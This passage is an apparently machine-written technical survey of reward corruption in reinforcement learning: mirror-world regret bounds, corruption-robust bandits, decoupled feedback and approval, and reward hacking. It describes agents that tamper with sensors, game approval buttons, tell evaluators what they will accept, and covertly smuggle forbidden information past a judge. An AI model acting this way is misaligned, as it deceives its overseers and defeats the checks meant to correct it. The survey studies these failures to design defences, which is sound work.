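and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it has in any world of the class.

In the model, an observed reward is false if it differs from the state's true reward, whatever the cause. The flawed scoring in the boat race and a hijacked reward channel both produce such states, so the bounds cover gaming as well as tampering.

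### Mirror worlds

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the designers cannot rule out any possible true reward function or corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻, in which good states are bad and bad states are good:

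$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s) \qquad\qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if r is a possible reward then 1 − r is too, and the mirror world also belongs to the class. Its corruption function undoes the reversal before doing whatever the original one did, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds:

$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

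A policy can respond only to what the agent observes. Any policy therefore visits the same states with the same probabilities in both worlds. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps

$$G(\mu, \pi) + G(\mu^-, \pi) = t$$

Let M be the most true reward that any policy can expect in μ, and m the least. The policy that earns m in μ earns t − m in the mirror world, which is the most that any policy can earn there. The regret of π is therefore M − G(μ, π) in the original world, and in the mirror world it is

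$$(t - m) - \big(t - G(\mu, \pi)\big) = G(\mu, \pi) - m$$

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Now choose the world in which M − m is largest. For that world, M − m is the regret of the worst policy, and no policy in the class can do worse, which gives the theorem:

$$\max_{\mu} \text{Reg}(\mu, \pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \max_{\mu} \text{Reg}(\mu, \check\pi)$$

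Suppose a robot has ten steps and can spend each one in either the kitchen or the shower. It observes a reward of 0.2 in the kitchen and 0.9 in the shower.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| True reward if the readings are correct | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it earns 2 + 7f in true reward when the readings are correct. The best policy earns 9, so the regret is 7(1 − f). In the mirror world, the robot earns 8 − 7f and the best policy earns 8, so the regret is 7f. A robot that always showers has a regret of 0 when the readings are correct and 7 in the mirror world. Splitting its time equally gives a regret of 3.5 in both worlds, and no other split has a lower maximum regret.

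If every corruption function is allowed, there is a worse pair of worlds than these two. The same readings could come from a world where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, or from one where those values are reversed. The robot's regret is 10f in one world and 10(1 − f) in the other, so it is at least 5 in one of them. Choosing a room by coin toss at each step guarantees an expected regret of at most 5, so the factor of one half cannot be improved for two rooms.

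With more states, the worst-case loss is larger than the theorem indicates. If the agent can move freely among n states, there is at least one state where it spends at most 1/n of its time. In some world with the same readings, that state has a true reward of 1 and every other state has 0. The agent's regret in that world is at least t(1 − 1/n), which for 100 states is 99 per cent of the available reward.

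### Why more experience does not help

In Cohen's thought experiment, an agent could discover what its reward measured by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera, because the two models predicted different rewards. No such experiment can distinguish mirror worlds, because they produce the same observations for every action. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, restates the problem as a game with two buttons, one of which scores a point. A scorekeeper reports each result accurately for four rounds, and then the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. The player will see the same reports in both cases, however long the game lasts.

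One independently checked result settles the question in Khah's game because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. A general corrupt-reward MDP has no such rule, so an agent that checks the true reward of the kitchen learns nothing about the shower unless it already knows something about how corruption in different states is related.

An agent can still do well on average despite the theorem. If the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to correct readings and 0.1 to the mirror world, always showering has an expected regret of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. But the robot's confidence stays at 0.9 however long it showers, because its experience is equally likely in both worlds, so its success depends entirely on whether its prior was right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot that bakes cakes instead faces the same difficulty, because the reward for cakes might be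 the false one.

They do not find the result surprising, because if every corruption function is allowed, nothing connects observed reward to true reward. The practical question is how much an agent can achieve when designers can rule out most kinds of corruption.

### When nearly all the readings are correct

If the observed reward never differed from the true reward by more than some small ε, an agent that maximised observed reward would lose at most 2ε a step. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because their examples violate it. The leaky casing, for instance, turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1.

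They instead limit the number of corrupt states. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, perhaps because the agent is back in the laboratory there, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy in three ways:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
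- High rewards are common among the risky states. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of them have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

The last condition rules out worlds in which only one state is good, the rest are worthless, and corruption makes the good one look worthless too. These conditions are far more favourable than those in most real tasks, so a negative result under them is stronger.

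Everitt and colleagues compare two Bayesian agents, one that maximises expected observed reward and one that maximises expected true reward. Their Theorem 16 states that for any number of risky states $|S_{\text{risky}}| \ge q > 1$, there is a class that meets all the assumptions and in which both agents have the same worst-case regret per step in the long run:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\text{Reg} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{risky}}|}$$

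The construction has n risky states, and the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step. Possible rewards are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Every safe state has the minimum reward of 1/n, so moving to one doesn't help the agent. At most two risky states are corrupt. The agent explores until it has seen every observed reward, then settles in the state it considers best. Everitt and colleagues build another world in which two observed rewards are false. In that world, the state the agent chose has the minimum true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1.

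With five risky states, the two worlds could be as follows.

| State | Observed reward | True reward, no corruption | True reward, two corrupt states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises observed reward stays in state 5. If two states are corrupt, it gets a true reward of 0.2 per step while the best policy gets 1, so it loses 0.8 per step, or 1 − 1/5. With 100 risky states, it could lose 0.99 per step even though 98 of the readings were correct.

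An agent that maximises true reward is no better at finding out which readings are false. It can observe a state's reward only while in that state, and each reading could be either true or false. So it too relies on its prior and settles in the state that the prior favours. Suppose it has learned to distrust perfect scores and chooses state 4. The class also contains a world in which states 1 and 4 are corrupt, and there the agent again earns 0.2 a step when it could earn 1. Even a prior that favoured the state with the lowest reading would not help, because in the world without corruption that state really is the worst.

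For the agent that aims at true reward, the theorem assumes that in at least one world of the class, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than every other once the agent has seen the observed rewards of all the states. For any non-trivial class, the priors that fail this condition have measure zero. A highly uniform prior may fail it by leaving the agent indifferent between several states. The theorem needs no such condition for the agent that aims at observed reward, because the construction gives that agent a single state with an observed reward of 1.

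The theorem shows that the two agents can do equally badly, not that they always do. A robot with good reason to believe that water damages its sensor will avoid the shower if it aims at true reward, but enter it if it aims at observed reward. The result also covers only the worst case, so an agent with a good prior may still do well on average.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, and quantilisation makes the agent's choice of state partly random.

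### Corruption with a limited budget

Other research limits the total amount of corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. Much of it concerns bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with only one state. At each of T steps, the agent chooses one of K actions, called arms, and observes a reward. An adversary may change the observed rewards, but the sizes of its changes can total at most C, the corruption budget. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards.

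Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, give a short proof that the loss must grow with this budget. They take K worlds, each with a different arm that pays ε while the others pay nothing. Whenever the agent pulls the good arm, the adversary changes the observed reward to 0, which it can afford to do C/ε times. Until then all the worlds look the same. After (K/2)(C/ε) steps, at least half the arms have had no more than C/ε pulls, and the good arm could be any of these. In that case the agent has lost at least

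$$\left(\frac{K}{2} - 1\right) C$$

For example, with ten arms, an ε of 0.1 and a budget of 20, the adversary can hide the good arm for 200 pulls. The agent can then spend 1,000 steps without finding it and lose at least 80 in true reward.

As in the mirror argument, the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, but here the corruption must end when the budget C runs out. An agent that knows C can allow for it. After N pulls of an arm, corruption can have shifted the arm's average reward by at most C/N. Wang and colleagues' algorithm adds this amount to its usual margin of error and discards an arm only if it still looks worse than another. One version has regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{KT\log T} + KC$, so for a fixed budget the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

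A newer matching pair of bounds comes from Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. Here an adversary may choose new weights at every step, and may also corrupt the observed reward after seeing which action the agent took. With K actions and a known budget, Di and Gu prove an upper bound that matches an earlier lower bound in its dependence on C:

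$$\text{upper: } \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC\big) \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } \Omega(dC)$$

The notation omits constants in both bounds and logarithmic factors in the upper bound. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the unavoidable part of the loss, and no algorithm can improve on the upper bound by more than these factors. The upper bound holds with high probability. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the lower bound.

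Rarely chosen actions make the upper bound difficult to prove. Standard algorithms divide the reward from an action by the probability of choosing it, to make up for the rounds when they don't choose it. If that probability is 0.01, one unit of corruption can shift the action's estimated reward by 100. An adversary that sees the action first can save its corruption budget for rounds when a rare action is chosen. Di and Gu limit how far one observation can move each estimate, whichever action the agent took, and adjust the rule for choosing actions to correct for the remaining error.

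*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026), from November, adds another lower bound for linear bandits whose weights stay fixed. It again uses a pair of worlds, and shows that any policy has a regret in one of them of at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left\{\sqrt{T}, \sqrt{C/\Delta}\right\}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best, C is at least 1/Δ and T is at least about 1/Δ². Corruption can therefore be costly even when, as in these worlds, it doesn't change which action is optimal. The paper's own upper bound does not quite match, since it has an extra factor of $\Delta^{-1/256}$.

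An agent that doesn't know C can be much easier to mislead. The 2020 paper on linear bandits shows this with two arms that give rewards of 1/4 and 1/8. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most R when there is no corruption. Each pull of the worse arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so the algorithm pulls it at most 8R times. Now raise that arm's true reward to 3/8, which makes it the better one, and let an adversary lower each reward from it by 1/4. The algorithm receives the same rewards as before and still pulls the arm at most 8R times, so the adversary's changes total at most 2R. An algorithm that learns quickly from uncorrupted rewards can therefore be misled with little corruption. With an R of 50 and 10,000 steps, changes totaling at most 100 cause a regret of at least 1,200.

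Results for full reinforcement learning problems may seem to contradict this. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) give an algorithm for finite MDPs in which an adversary can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Over T episodes, it achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ without knowing the amount of corruption C, which matches a known lower bound. It runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and compares their results. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports the same dependence with separate corruption budgets for rewards and transitions.

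This is because Wei and colleagues use a weaker adversary and count corruption differently. Their adversary must choose its changes before it sees the agent's action, and they count the largest change to any action's reward at each step, even if the agent doesn't take that action. In the two-arm example, the adversary would have to lower the better arm's reward at all 10,000 steps, for a total corruption of 2,500 instead of 100.

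### Corruption that the agent can seek out

The corruption from a leaky casing has no fixed limit, because the casing produces a false reward for as long as the robot is in the shower. Suppose the robot works for 1,000 hours. Under Wei and colleagues' way of counting corruption, the casing adds 1 to C every hour, even while the robot is in the kitchen. C reaches 1,000, so a regret bound of $\sqrt{T} + C$ is larger than all the reward the robot could have earned.

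If only the rewards that the robot observes count, C equals the number of hours it spends in the shower. Its own choices then determine the size of the budget, and an algorithm that favours high observed rewards will increase it. Take Wang and colleagues' algorithm with a budget of 20. Cleaning has an observed and true reward of 0.8, while the shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The algorithm tries both equally often, and rejects cleaning once twice the allowance for corruption is less than the difference between them:

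$$2 \times \frac{20}{N} < 1 - 0.8$$

The robot rejects cleaning after 200 hours of cleaning and 200 hours in the shower, by which time it has encountered ten times as much corruption as the guarantee allows. It spends the remaining 600 hours in the shower. An allowance for random noise would only delay the mistake. With a budget of 100, the robot would not reject cleaning within 1,000 hours, but it would still spend half of them in the shower and lose 400 in true reward.

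An adversary in a bandit problem has to keep corrupting rewards to mislead the agent, whereas a permanent flaw misleads it without further interference. The agent's search for reward can have the same effect as an adversary placing the flaw where it does the most harm. Everitt and colleagues note that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly those that the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were scattered at random. This is a reason to take worst-case results seriously even when there is no adversary. For the same reason, a proof that an algorithm tolerates a fixed amount of corruption gives little assurance about an agent that can produce more.

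### Training an agent to report what it knows

Designers might try to avoid the mirror problem by asking a capable agent which of its rewards are false. Its answer would be useful only if training had made it honest about facts that the designers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training on feedback cannot guarantee such honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

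In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. It scores 1 if its answer matches a human engineer's best guess. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtle faults in code designed to conceal them. The training could produce an agent that gives the answer it believes to be true, or one that gives the answer it expects the engineer to accept. The paper calls the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Both get a perfect score in training and give different answers only on code that fools the engineer.

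The proof similarly takes one utility function that rewards true answers and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both functions have the same optimal policies there, so an agent that maximises agreement everywhere is also optimal on the training data. If the training method isn't biased towards any of the agents that are optimal on that data, it may produce this one, which will give false answers wherever the evaluator is mistaken.

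The no-free-lunch theorem also relies on alternatives that cannot be told apart. In a corrupt-reward MDP, the agent cannot distinguish between two worlds, and no policy does well in both. Here the trainers cannot distinguish between two agents, although one of them is just what they want. Mirror worlds look the same forever, but these agents differ outside training, so the right test could reveal the difference. The test would have to include questions that the evaluator gets wrong, and someone else would have to know the answers.

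The no-free-lunch theorem also reaches a stronger conclusion. It gives a minimum loss for every policy, while the latent-knowledge theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible and doesn't estimate how likely or how harmful it would be.

A companion theorem gives a more definite result without using indistinguishable alternatives. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, the agent scores highest by repeating those mistakes, so every agent that is optimal on the training data is dishonest. This holds for almost all environments in which the best answers depend on the circumstances and the answers affect only the score.

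The impossibility result covers only training methods that judge an agent by its behaviour and do not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. It would not cover a method that could examine an agent's internal workings and reliably favour an honest agent over an evaluation simulator. The paper suggests using such internal evidence to provide feedback, but it does not offer a method for doing so.

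## Guarantees from feedback that the agent's current state cannot corrupt

The agents in Theorem 16 failed because they could observe a state's reward only while they were in that state. If the shower falsifies every reading taken there, the agent cannot detect the error from readings taken elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues (2017) show that the problem can become solvable if the agent can also learn about the shower's reward from other places, for instance by asking somebody in the kitchen.

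### Observing one state from another

Feedback is decoupled when the agent can receive it about a state other than the one it is in. The formal definition replaces the single observed reward function of a corrupt-reward MDP with a separate function $\hat R_s$ for each state s. When the agent is in s, it receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle$$

Here s′ is a state drawn at random, which may be s itself, and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward that s′ appears to have when observed from s. If the agent can learn nothing about s′ from s, the second entry is a blank, written #. Ordinary reward is the special case in which every entry is blank except the one for the agent's own state.

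Decoupling alone does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorem. If every state may be corrupt, the robot might get the same false answer about the shower everywhere and be unable to tell it from a true one. Everitt and colleagues therefore again assume that some states may be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. But "corrupt" now describes the state where the agent makes an observation. If only the shower is corrupt, anything the robot learns there may be false, even about the kitchen, while everything it learns in the kitchen is true, even about the shower. This definition fits sensor faults, since water on a sensor affects every reading taken in the shower, whatever the reading is about.

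The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below gives the reward of state 1, then state 2.

| Feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

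With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require two corrupt states, because both observed pairs would be false. With ordinary feedback, (0, 0) and (1, 1) would each require only one corrupt state, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0). It can still safely choose state 2, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining cases. If two states may be corrupt, as in Theorem 16, the agent may have no safe choice.

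### Learning the true reward by majority vote

Theorem 19 of the paper generalises the example. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other, and at least one of these conditions holds for every state s′:

- The agent can observe s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe s′ from more than 2q states.

Then some policy learns the entire true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

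The proof uses a majority vote. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Without such a reading, the agent has more than 2q readings, of which at most q are false. More than q are therefore correct, and since the correct ones all agree, the most common value is the true reward. With two corrupt states, five readings are enough because at least three are correct. Four are not, since two might give 0.9 and two 0.2, and the agent could not tell which pair was false.

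Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions would be enough, because the agent can work out which states are corrupt and ignore what it observes there. If q is 1, for example, an agent that can show one reading to be false knows which state is corrupt and can trust what it observes in all the others.

To collect the votes, the agent has to observe every state from every place that offers a view of it. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random. Let D be the diameter, which is the expected length of the quickest journey between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The best route to a given state arrives within 2D steps at least half the time, and a random walk among |A| actions happens to follow that route for 2D steps with probability $1/|A|^{2D}$. The expected time to reach the state is then at most $4D|A|^{2D}$. On each visit, the agent has a 1/|S| chance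 of receiving feedback about the particular state it still needs, and there are |S|² combinations to collect, so the expected total is at most

$$N = 4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

For a house with ten states, four actions and a diameter of 5, N is about 21 billion steps. At one action a second, that would take more than 660 years. Doubling the diameter raises N to about 44 quadrillion steps.

The exponential term arises because the agent explores at random, and a better explorer could avoid it. A robot that already knew the layout of the same house could return to any chosen state in about six steps and would need at most 6,000 steps in all. The theorem thus proves that the true reward is learnable, but it does not provide a practical way to learn it. The factor |S|³ is harder to avoid, because no agent can visit every state when each camera image counts as a separate one. Everitt and colleagues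 leave open what conditions would suffice for an agent that has to generalise from the states it has seen.

### From learning the reward to earning it

Theorem 20 concerns the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. Under the same conditions, its average regret vanishes:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\text{Reg} = 0$$

In Theorem 16, the same agent, with the same goal and reasoning but different data, could lose nearly all the available reward at every step.

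The proof compares it with a simpler agent that wanders until it knows the true reward function and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning how to act when the rewards can be trusted. In every world of the class, the simpler agent's regret over t steps is at most

$$N + c\,D\,|S|\sqrt{t\,|A|\log t} + \sqrt{t}$$

where c is a constant. The first term assumes that the agent loses everything while it wanders, the second is UCRL2's own regret, and the third allows for a small chance that UCRL2 fails. For large t, all three are small compared with t.

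By Hutter's lemma on Bayes-optimal policies, the Bayesian agent's regret in a world with prior probability w is then at most 1/w times this bound. This regret is a loss of true reward, so the result is reassuring, unlike the one for an agent that maximises observed reward. However, the bound is larger than t, and so guarantees nothing, until t exceeds N, and it is a hundred times weaker for a world the agent gives a prior of 0.01.

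### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Ordinary reward meets the conditions only when there is no corruption to worry about, which means either q is 0 or every state is safe. The agent can observe each state from just one place, and any state that isn't safe must be observable from more than 2q places.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning does much better in the version where a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. If the robot can receive an evaluation of the shower while it is back in the laboratory, and the laboratory is safe, the first condition holds no matter how many other states are corrupt.

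An agent could also learn what people value from stories, including news reports and novels. A story can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear one almost anywhere, so the second condition is realistic. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. Stories heard elsewhere would outweigh these, but a bias in how the designers selected the stories would affect what the agent hears everywhere.

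Inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. The agent watches a person act and infers the person's reward function. An action mostly reveals how the person ranks the states within easy reach, so the agent may get evidence about each state from only a few states. Some AI safety researchers argued that such agents have no incentive to corrupt their data because they use it only as evidence, while others argued that they are as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

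Everitt and colleagues answer with an abstract example, which a robotic wheelchair can illustrate. The chair can drive to the kitchen, drive to the hall, or wait and let its owner steer with a lever. In the kitchen the lever has no effect. In the hall, the chair always registers a push to stay in the hall, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen. Two explanations fit:

- The owner wants to be in the kitchen. The chair misreads the lever in the hall, and the owner's pushes towards the kitchen work half the time.
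- The owner wants to be in the hall. The chair reads the lever correctly, but pushes to stay there fail half the time.

Both explanations predict the same observations forever. If the chair considers a faulty sensor less likely than a sound one, it concludes that the owner wants the hall and stays there. If the owner wanted the kitchen, this is the worst possible result, even though the chair was trying to help and never sought false evidence. Its sensor works perfectly in the kitchen, but the owner's pushes have no effect there, so they provide no evidence about what the owner wants.

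Everitt and colleagues add that this case had to be far more contrived than the shower example, so inverse reinforcement learners may be less vulnerable in practice. They expect agents that combine several kinds of feedback to be the safest, and note that people also learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### Asking about one action while taking another

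*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a form of decoupling that requires only a small change to standard training algorithms. The feedback is a person's approval δ(s, a), a rating of action a in state s that takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore doesn't plan ahead and learns to choose the action with the highest rating. In each state, it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks for a rating of the second, k, called the query. It adjusts its policy using only the rating of k.

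Suppose the robot can clean, which the owner rates at 1, or press a button, which the owner rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. A robot that gets ratings of the action it has just taken receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the robot presses with probability x, the expected ratings are

$$\text{query about cleaning: } 1 + 10x \qquad\qquad \text{query about pressing: } 0 + 10x$$

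Cleaning comes out ahead by 1 whatever x is, because the button raises both ratings equally.

This is an example of additive, query-independent corruption, in which the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The offset $c_{s'}$ can depend on the state s′ that follows the agent's action, but not on the query. Uesato and colleagues first prove a result for policy gradients, a method that changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to the feedback times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes k more likely. The action taken determines s′, and k is independent of that action, so the expected change splits into two parts:

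$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1. The expected change is therefore the same as it would be without corruption, though individual changes can still be very noisy if the offsets are large. The theorem also concerns only the direction of learning, and for most neural networks nobody can prove that following this direction leads to the best policy.

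Uesato and colleagues prove that in Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. This version needs a correction because the policy changes during training, even though the two draws are independent at any one moment. When the policy favours the button, the robot both presses more and asks about pressing more. It then updates its estimate for pressing mostly while the ratings are inflated, and its estimate for cleaning mostly while they are not. The correction makes each update larger in proportion to how rarely the agent asks that query. In a simple simulation of this problem, the corrected algorithm favoured the right action over 80 per cent of the time in 98 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent of runs for the uncorrected one.

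The person giving the ratings doesn't have to recognise tampering. The owner in the example can rate the button at 0 just because pressing it cleans nothing. The agent also doesn't learn to avoid tampering as such, so it may still press a button that happens to be in its way.

### When the corruption depends on the question

Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings only of queries about themselves. Suppose the button adds 10 to ratings of pressing and leaves ratings of cleaning unchanged. The expected ratings are then 1 for cleaning and 10x for pressing, so pressing has the higher expected rating when x exceeds 0.1. A robot that starts below this threshold will learn to press even less, while one that starts above it will learn to press all the time.

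They suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold if such actions are rare enough, and the example supports this when each action's effect lasts a single step. If one press alters the ratings permanently, keeping x small only delays the problem.

Other violations are milder, such as a button that replaces every rating with 10. The expected ratings would then be 1 − x + 10x for cleaning and 10x for pressing. Cleaning's expected rating would still be higher by 1 − x, so the robot would have trouble learning only if it pressed the button nearly all the time.

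The theory also assumes that the approval is accurate before anything corrupts it. This is a demanding assumption, because the owner has to foresee the consequences of actions that the agent may never take. *MONA*, whose method also relies on approval, points out that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to make the person giving approval believe that an action will turn out well. If the owner wrongly approves of an action, the error is in δ itself, and drawing the query separately does not remove it.

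### When one cause corrupts every source

Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the sources fail separately. Suppose the robot has convinced its owner that long showers keep it in good repair. The owner then gives the same false answer in the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory, so asking again adds no information. Every state where the robot can ask is corrupt, so there is no safe state and the number of observations cannot exceed 2q. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits sensor faults, and that errors by the person giving the feedback probably need a different analysis.

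Asking several people for feedback helps if most of them are right. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated evaluators. They used a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree. It worked when 20 per cent of the evaluators shared a bias, but collapsed at 60 per cent because it treated the biased majority as the reliable group.

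Their alternative occasionally compares the ratings with a trusted check, such as a known safety rule, and multiplies each evaluator's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where ℓ is the evaluator's error on that check and η sets how fast trust falls. If the biased evaluators' average error exceeds the accurate ones' by at least γ, then after n checks the total weight of the biased group is at most

$$\frac{\text{number biased}}{\text{number accurate}} \times e^{-\eta\gamma n}$$

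With 80 biased evaluators, 20 accurate ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, twelve checks bring the biased group's weight below 1 per cent. The checks have the same role as safe states in Theorem 19, since a little feedback that the agent can trust helps more than many votes. When all the evaluators were biased, the method had no accurate evaluators to shift weight to and could not recover the best policy.

The checks also have to cover the subjects on which evaluators are wrong. In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's tests, the biased evaluators overrated a worthless square of "candy" and played down the danger of lava. The checks covered only the lava, but that was enough to expose them. Evaluators who were honest about lava and wrong only about candy would have kept their influence. The paper proves that an evaluator with a large bias must lose influence, but the proof assumes that the checks give an unbiased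 estimate of the true reward, which checks on lava alone don't provide.

A separate judge may not help either if the agent's work influences that judge. *MONA* reports a test in which an agent summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. Its approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of a model made from the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on it.

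An agent that plans ahead might corrupt its sources deliberately. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe an agent whose reward comes from a predictor that keeps learning from decoupled data. At first the predictor gives low reward for corrupting the data, because it has learned that this is bad based on the data collected so far. But if the agent supplies false data for long enough, the predictor may start to reward the corruption, and the later gains can outweigh the early losses. Making the predictor learn more slowly reduces this risk but also makes its mistakes harder for people to correct. Theorem 19 does not cover such an agent, because it assumes that the number of corrupt states is limited and that the agent cannot change which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence as an open problem.

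## Guarantees from optimising a flawed score less hard

Decoupled feedback helps only if the designers can supply it. If the agent has only a flawed reward, the designers can still stop it from optimising that reward too hard. The bounds on this approach, like those for the corrupt-reward MDP, cover both tampering and poorly written rules.

### Rewards that can never mislead

Researchers call a reward function that stands in for the true one a proxy. Limits on optimisation would be unnecessary if designers could find a proxy that was safe to optimise without restraint. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Write J for a policy's expected return. A proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies π and π′ with

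$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

Suppose the house robot has ten hours. Its true reward is 1 for each hour it spends cleaning the kitchen or the hall, but the proxy counts only the kitchen hours. Five hours in the kitchen and three in the hall earn a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 8. Six hours in the kitchen and none in the hall earn 6 on both. Switching to the second plan raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable, even though it rewards nothing that the owner dislikes.

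Skalse and colleagues show that this is nearly always the case. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically, or one of them ranks all policies equal, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. When the agent can choose any stochastic policy, a proxy is therefore unhackable only in those two cases. The same holds for any set of policies that includes every sufficiently small adjustment to at least one of its members.

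A finite list of policies allows more proxies that never reverse the true order of two policies. Suppose the robot can only do nothing, spend five hours in the kitchen, or spend five hours in the kitchen and three in the hall. The proxy scores these at 0, 5 and 5, and the true scores are 0, 5 and 8, so the proxy misses a difference but never reverses one. Skalse and colleagues prove that such proxies exist for every finite list, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their proof: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. To use this result, designers would have to restrict the agent to the list.

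Unhackability is also a very strict requirement. The kitchen-only proxy is hackable, yet the robot's best policy under it is to spend ten hours in the kitchen, which earns the full true reward of 10. A hackable proxy can therefore have an optimum that is also good under the true reward, and the theorem does not establish how much true reward an agent will lose.

### Errors in the agent's model of the world

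A model-based agent can go wrong even with a correct reward function, because its learned model of the world may be inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to this case, calling two transition models exploitable if one policy is better than another under the first model and worse under the second. The paper proves that any two models are exploitable on the same large sets of policies, unless the models rank the policies identically or one model ranks all the policies equally.

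The earlier proof does not carry over because a policy's return is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. The new proof uses how the two returns change when the policy changes slightly. If some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other, a small step in each direction gives the two policies that the definition requires. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in a region, the models must agree on every ranking because the two returns are smooth. The theorem still applies if the designers consider only policies close to optimal or close to deterministic.

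For finite lists of policies, the paper finds no general guarantee like the one for rewards. Its counterexample is mild, though, because every possible transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so the agent cannot be misled.

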